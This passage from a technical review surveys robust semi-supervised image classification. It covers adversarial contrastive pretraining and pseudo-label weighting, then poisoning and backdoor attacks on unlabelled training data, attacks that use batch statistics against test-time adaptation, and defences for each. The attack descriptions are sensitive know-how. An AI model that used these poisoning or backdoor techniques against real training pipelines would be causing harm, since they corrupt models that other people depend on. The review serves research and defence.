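Another approach is to learn robust features before using any labels. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced ACL, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and different features for different images. ACL also perturbs the copies adversarially, so the network learns features that resist attack. Labels are then needed only to map those features to classes. In the paper's semi-supervised experiments, cutting the labels from 10% to 1% lowered clean accuracy by only 1.00 points and robust accuracy by only 0.42 points.

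Strong data augmentation helps contrastive learning find useful features but makes the training images unlike the test images. So DynACL, from *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023), gradually weakens the augmentation during training and shifts weight from the clean contrastive loss to the adversarial one. The benefit is largest when labels are scarcest. With 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the DynACL++ variant had four times the robust accuracy of basic self-training.

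Gowal and colleagues (2021) also worked on self-supervised robustness with few labels. Wu and colleagues cite them for the observation that robust self-training often deteriorates badly on CIFAR-10 with less than 10% of the labels.

Pretraining doesn't remove the need for good pseudo-labels. Wu and colleagues compared SNORD trained from scratch with SNORD started from the pretrained DynACL++ network. With pretraining, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.47% to 50.37% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, but fell from 23.42% to 23.19% on CIFAR-100 with 5%, where more than 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The two approaches each take just over 30 hours on CIFAR images.

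### Weighting the images and weakening the attack

Yang and colleagues keep the FixMatch labelling model and change the robust loss. TRADES penalises every change in a prediction, but an attack adds to the robust error only if the prediction was right to begin with. They therefore multiply the KL term for each unlabelled image by a weight:

w = ½ Σ tᵢpᵢ(x) + ½ (1 − Σ tᵢpᵢ(x′))

Here t is the labelling model's prediction, and p(x) and p(x′) are the robust model's predictions for the clean and attacked images. The weight is large when p(x) is close to t and p(x′) is far from it. For the cat photograph and its altered copy, the weight is 0.67 if t is (0.9, 0.1, 0). If t is (0, 0.1, 0.9), the labelling model has classified the animal as a horse, and the weight falls to 0.48. Training then does less to stabilise a prediction that is probably wrong.

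With 500 CIFAR-10 labels, the weights raised AutoAttack accuracy from 43.93% to 50.76%. With every label known, a supervised version of the method gained only 0.25 points over TRADES. The semi-supervised method reached 51.72% with 4,000 labels, the same as TRADES with all 50,000 on the same network. (The paper says in one place that it selected models on the test set and in another that it used a validation set, so its figures may be slightly too high.)

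Ye and colleagues change the attack used in training. For each image, they run PGD and then move the perturbed image back towards the original until it is past the decision boundary by no more than a set margin. A binary search finds that point without further gradient computations. They train on both this milder example and the full PGD example. The bound on the attack also grows during training, from zero to 10/255, before settling at 8/255.

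They gave every method the same type of labelling model, trained with FixMatch. These are accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and online targets (Uesato and colleagues) | 49.33 | 45.39 | 25.75 |
| Robust self-training | 50.68 | 49.12 | 26.18 |
| Milder attacks | 51.21 | 49.83 | 26.39 |
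| Adaptive weights | 51.67 | 45.00 | 25.10 |
| Milder attacks and adaptive weights | 52.00 | 53.21 | 25.79 |

With good labels, robust self-training, a method from 2019, comes within 1.4 points of the best result on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. The gap is larger on SVHN, but results there were unstable, and the runs with adaptive weights alone had a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

Weak attacks can overstate robustness here as well. Yang and colleagues compared their method with ARMOURED, a 2021 method that uses several views of the data to choose reliable pseudo-labels. ARMOURED had 55.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD but 35.24% under AutoAttack, a gap they attribute to gradient masking. Their own method had lower accuracy under PGD (52.43%) but higher accuracy under AutoAttack (47.41%).

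### Where the best results stand

Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) use a more thorough training attack in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*. Besides changing the prediction, the attack pushes the image's internal features away from those of other images that the model currently assigns to the same class. The pseudo-labels come from Mean Teacher. Replacing them with labels from a supervised model lowered the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under four attacks from 59.40% to 54.88% on CIFAR-10.

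The table compares the strongest CIFAR-10 results. The networks differ in size, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

| Method | Labels | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNORD | 90 | ResNet-18 | 76.83 | 49.74 |
| SNORD | 450 | ResNet-18 | 80.60 | 49.47 |
| Adaptive weights | 500 | Wide ResNet 28-5 | 82.93 | 50.76 |
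| SNORD | 4,500 | ResNet-18 | 82.73 | 49.14 |
| Milder attacks and adaptive weights | 4,000 | Wide ResNet 28-5 | 84.61 | 52.00 |
| Contrastive attack (2025) | 4,000 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 80.93 | 52.23 |

The 2025 method has the highest robust accuracy, but it leads by only 0.23 points and uses a larger network. On CIFAR-100 it reached 21.87% with 10,000 labels, well below the 26.39% that Ye and colleagues obtained with 4,000. Zhang, Wu and Yang did not include SNORD, adaptive weights or the milder attacks in their comparison.

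Good labels are not sufficient on their own, as an experiment by Ghosh, Xu and Zhang shows in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. They varied the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images and always added 50,000 unlabelled ones from Tiny Images. One of their labelling models was CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text from the internet, whose accuracy did not depend on the number of CIFAR-10 labels:

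| Share of CIFAR-10 labels | Accuracy of CLIP (%) | Clean accuracy of robust model (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.8 | 83.9 | 40.5 |
| 10% | 86.8 | 85.3 | 43.2 |
| 20% | 86.8 | 85.6 | 47.7 |
| 100% | 86.8 | 86.5 | 57.4 |

Robust accuracy fell by 17 points as the labelled set shrank, while clean accuracy fell by less than three. A likely reason is that the robust model was trained on fewer CIFAR-10 images, since the unlabelled images came from another collection. Wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the drop, because the labelling model was equally accurate throughout. SNORD and the other methods in the previous table kept the remaining CIFAR-10 images as unlabelled data, so using fewer labels did not reduce the number of CIFAR-10 images they trained on.

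## Attacks that enter through the unlabelled data

In the experiments so far, the attacker could change only the images that a trained model had to classify. An attacker who can also add images to the training data (a poisoning attack) has more options, and the unlabelled data is the easiest part to poison. People collect it in bulk, often from the internet, and rarely check it, because careful checking would take almost as much work as labelling.

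Self-labelling also lets an attacker who can't label images directly influence the labels the model assigns, by choosing which unlabelled images it trains on. Confirmation bias then makes the model increasingly confident in those labels, as it does with accidental mistakes.

### A bridge between two clusters

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes an attack meant to make a model misclassify one particular test image as a class the attacker chooses, such as a certain dog as a cat. The attacker adds to the unlabelled data a series of images that change gradually from a correctly labelled cat into the dog. Adding the dog photograph alone usually fails, because the model labels it "dog". With the series, the model first learns to label the images nearest the cat as "cat". Consistency training then extends that label to the next image, which differs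 only slightly, and so on until it reaches the dog. In one FixMatch run, the model recognised the start of the series after ten epochs and began to misclassify the target around epoch 80.

This turns the cluster assumption against the model, because the attacker fills the gap between two clusters at one spot.

Carlini attacked MixMatch, FixMatch and UDA, a consistency method similar to FixMatch. The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded at two attack sizes, measured as a share of the unlabelled data. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images.

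| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | not tested | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Comparable attacks on supervised training, using correctly labelled images, needed to poison about 1% of the data. The poisoned models were as accurate as before on other test images, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

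The attacker in these tests knew at least one of the labelled training images. When the attacker knew none of them and poisoned 1% of the data, all of the attacks made the model misclassify the target, but only about half produced the chosen class.

### Are more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini also tested four older methods on CIFAR-10: virtual adversarial training, Mean Teacher, the Π-model and ordinary pseudo-labelling. They reached only about 60% accuracy, and the attack rarely worked on them, whereas it succeeded more than 80% of the time on the three newer methods. To check whether accuracy was the reason, Carlini trained the newer methods for fewer steps on a smaller network, which lowered their accuracy to 70–80%. Across all the models, the attack succeeded more often when accuracy was higher. Carlini suggests that better methods extract more meaning from the unlabelled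 data, including the attacker's examples.

Training time could explain some of this pattern, because the wrong label takes many epochs to spread along the series and the weakened models were trained for fewer. In a separate test of 1,600 FixMatch models with shortened training and half the unlabelled data, the success rate was only 51%.

Extra labels, by contrast, made MixMatch and UDA both more accurate and harder to poison, presumably because the models relied less on their own predictions. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, five of eight attacks succeeded against each method. With 4,000 labels, one succeeded against MixMatch and two against UDA. FixMatch was no harder to poison with more labels, as seven of eight attacks succeeded in both cases.

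### Finding the planted images

Standard remedies don't suit this problem well. One is to retrain the finished model on data known to be clean, but people use semi-supervised learning because they have little such data. Another is to look for clusters of near-identical images. This caught Carlini's attacks, but an attacker could evade it by making the images differ in ways that the similarity measure doesn't detect.

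Carlini therefore proposed watching how predictions change during training. Many neighbours influence the label of an ordinary unlabelled image, while a planted image depends mainly on the other planted ones. If d_u(k) is the change in the model's prediction for image u between epochs k and k + 1, the influence of u on another image v is measured, in essence, by

Σₖ ‖d_u(k) − d_v(k + 1)‖²

A small value means that the prediction for v changes as the prediction for u did one epoch earlier. The defence averages this value over each image's five closest neighbours and removes images with very low averages.

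In a FixMatch run with 0.2% of the data poisoned, the average was about 0.02 for ordinary images and below 0.0002 for every planted one. The method separated the two groups perfectly in every task where the attack had worked. Where the attack had failed, the method found every planted image but also flagged about 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, and removing those usually does little harm to the model. The defence doubles the training time because the model must be retrained after the clean-up, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it.

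### Backdoors

A backdoor attack makes a model predict the attacker's chosen class for any test image that carries a certain pattern, called the trigger, while the model behaves normally on other images. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) found that existing backdoor attacks mostly failed against semi-supervised methods. Strong augmentation cut out or distorted the triggers, and the model often gave the poisoned images labels the attacker didn't want.

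Their own attack avoids the labelling problem by adding a trigger only to images that belong to the chosen class. The model labels these images correctly and with growing confidence. It can fit the labels by learning either the trigger or the appearance of the class. The trigger is easier to learn because it is the same in every poisoned image, while the appearance of horses, for example, varies.

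Attacks that poisoned at most 0.2% of the training data succeeded more than 80% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of method and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 96.8% against MixMatch and 88.1% against FixMatch. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) reports average success rates of up to 96.9% for other simple attacks on the unlabelled data.

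For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the trigger changes each colour value by at most 20/255. This is two and a half times the standard bound for adversarial perturbations, but the attacker needs no gradients at test time and can use the same pattern on every image.

Semi-supervised learning is more exposed to backdoors because so much of its data goes unchecked; self-labelling is not the root cause. When Shejwalkar and colleagues used the same attack on fully supervised training with strong augmentation, it succeeded 88.9% of the time, about as often as against FixMatch.

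### Defences against backdoors

Defences from supervised learning helped little. Shejwalkar and colleagues applied four to FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and the most effective lowered the attack's success rate from 88.1% to 64.0% but also reduced clean accuracy by five points. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) proposes a defence specifically for triggers with a repeating pattern.

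Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, combine three measures. They blur the images slightly, which weakens fine patterns. Early in training, when the backdoor forms fastest, they replace pseudo-labels with complementary labels, which name classes an image does not belong to. Later they blend unlabelled images with labelled ones from other classes, so that the trigger no longer points to a single class. These are percentages for FixMatch under the attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues:

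| Data | Clean accuracy, undefended | Attack success | Clean accuracy, defended | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 2.5 |
| SVHN | 94.5 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 0.5 |
| STL-10 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 91.8 | 65.4 | 3.2 |

The defence lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost six points, although according to the paper's abstract it does not sacrifice clean accuracy. Complementary labels alone reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.2%, but they also lowered clean accuracy to 86.4%. Confident pseudo-labels thus contribute to both the accuracy and the vulnerability, and the blending step recovers most of the lost accuracy. All five attacks in the experiments predate the defence, so the results don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

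### Tent: minimising entropy after deployment

Some models keep learning from unlabelled data while they are in use. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) designed the best-known method of this kind, Tent, for test images that differ from the training images, for instance because of fog or a faulty sensor.

Tent works on the network's normalisation layers. For each internal feature, such a layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

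x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Normally all four values stay fixed after training. For each batch of test images, Tent does the following:

1. Discard the old μ and σ and compute new ones from the current batch.
2. Predict a class for every image in the batch.
3. Compute the average entropy of these predictions.
4. Change γ and β in the direction that lowers the entropy, and leave all other parameters alone.
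5. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

Suppose a feature had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, but fog raises its values for three test images to 3, 4 and 5. All three are extreme when normalised with the training statistics. Normalising with the batch's own mean of 4 and standard deviation of 0.82 turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which are in the usual range of the values that later layers were trained on.

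The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. This restriction matters, because updating the whole network never improved on the original model. These are the errors in per cent:

| Test images | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with severe corruptions | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 with severe corruptions | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| Handwritten digits, trained on SVHN | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
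| SVHN, trained on handwritten digits | 71.3 | not reported | 79.8 |

On the corrupted images, most of the gain came from the new statistics and a smaller part from entropy minimisation. In the last row, most predictions were already wrong, and Tent made them worse. This fits the tumour experiment described earlier, where entropy minimisation helped a mildly skewed model and ruined a strongly skewed one.

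The risk grows if the model keeps adapting as conditions change. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), early errors distort the parameters, which makes later pseudo-labels noisier and the model's confidence less reliable, causing further errors. The model may also forget what it learned in training, and there are no labels to reveal the decline. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two remedies. EATA adapts only to images whose entropy is below a threshold, and SAR looks for parameters where small changes hardly affect the entropy.

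### Changing the predictions for other people's images

A conventional classifier predicts each image's label separately, whereas Tent's predictions depend on the whole batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious images in a batch can therefore change the predictions for other users' untouched images.

In the fog example, suppose an attacker adds a fourth image whose feature value is 20. The batch mean rises to 8 and the standard deviation to about 7, so the third image's normalised value falls from 1.22 to −0.43. If the class depends on the sign, the prediction for the third image changes even though the attacker didn't alter that image.

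The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the attack made the model assign a chosen wrong class to one harmless image in a batch of 200. All the test images had artificial corruptions.

| Test images | Malicious share of batch | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 25.9 | 23.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 92.8 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 93.7 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet | 5% | 99.5 | 98.7 |

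An attacker can also target all the harmless images in a batch at once. When 10% of each ImageNet batch was malicious, Tent's error on these harmless images rose from 45% to 75%.

The attack works through the batch statistics, so entropy minimisation is not the main weakness here. In every row of the table, the attack succeeds more often when the model skips the entropy step, by up to 21 percentage points. That doesn't make the entropy step a defence, because the attackers didn't account for it when they computed their images.

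Wu and colleagues tested several defences on ImageNet. Starting from an adversarially trained network stopped most small attacks, but 32 malicious images in a batch of 200 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Another defence mixes the batch statistics with those from training, which an attacker can't change. If the training statistics get a weight of 60%, the third image in the fog example keeps a positive value, 0.40, despite the attack. This also weakens adaptation, since without an attacker all three foggy images would get large positive values. In the experiments, this weight didn't reduce accuracy and, with an adversarially trained network, lowered the attack's success rate to about 20% for 20 malicious images. Using only training statistics in the last few layers helped further, but larger attacks could still succeed.

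These attackers knew the model's current parameters and could see the other images in the batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider this unrealistic for an online service. Their attacker knows only the original model and the answers to its own queries. Against this attacker, adaptation methods were still vulnerable, but more robust than earlier work had suggested.

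### Unknown classes and confidence thresholds

Unlabelled images from unknown classes can do harm even without an attacker, as the earlier tests of VAT and FixMatch showed. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 40 labels and 50,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, then added images from other collections. The last column shows how often an added image passed FixMatch's confidence threshold late in training, relative to a CIFAR-10 image.

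| Added images | Share of unlabelled data | FixMatch accuracy (%) | FlexMatch accuracy (%) | Relative pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.3 | 79.2 | |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 62.5 | 64.3 | 2.2 |
| STL-10 | 50% | 63.4 | 68.4 | 2.0 |
| SVHN | 50% | 70.5 | 69.4 | 2.8 |
| Random noise | 50% | 69.0 | 71.0 | 1.1 |
| Textures | 10% | 73.3 | 77.0 | 3.9 |

Images similar to CIFAR-10 did the most damage. Textures were probably harmless because there were so few of them. When each source made up a tenth of the data, no source lowered FixMatch's accuracy by more than half a point. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that the threshold filters out clearly unrelated images such as textures, but at that share textures passed almost as often as SVHN digits and more often than CIFAR-100 images.

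The paper mainly warns that stable accuracy can hide internal damage. Its clearest indicator of this damage is the KL divergence between the model's average prediction on the unlabelled images and a uniform distribution. When SVHN digits made up half the data, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.55 for FixMatch, while accuracy hardly changed. However, the average includes the digits, which have no correct class in this task. A model that classified every CIFAR-10 image correctly and called every digit a "ship" would have a divergence of 0.63. The indicator therefore shows that foreign images are present and that the model groups them together, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the real classes less well.

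A confidence threshold keeps out most accidental contamination. Late in training, foreign images passed at most about 6% as often as real ones in any test. But a low pass rate at that stage doesn't guarantee safety. CIFAR-100 images did far more harm to FixMatch than SVHN digits did, although they passed slightly less often, perhaps because more of them had passed earlier in training.

Confidence thresholds are a much weaker defence against deliberate poisoning, because an attacker can choose images that the model will label confidently. FixMatch has a strict threshold but was still the easiest method to poison in Carlini's main experiments. Backdoor images pass the threshold because their pseudo-labels are correct. During test-time adaptation, a threshold like EATA's limits which images affect the entropy update, but every image in the batch can still affect the normalisation statistics.

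Su and colleagues designed an attack that disrupts entropy minimisation by making predictions uncertain. Because a threshold can weaken this attack, they added a second one that makes the model confident in a wrong class. They still consider thresholds a promising defence, along with data augmentation, averaging the parameters over time, and randomly resetting some parameters to their original values.
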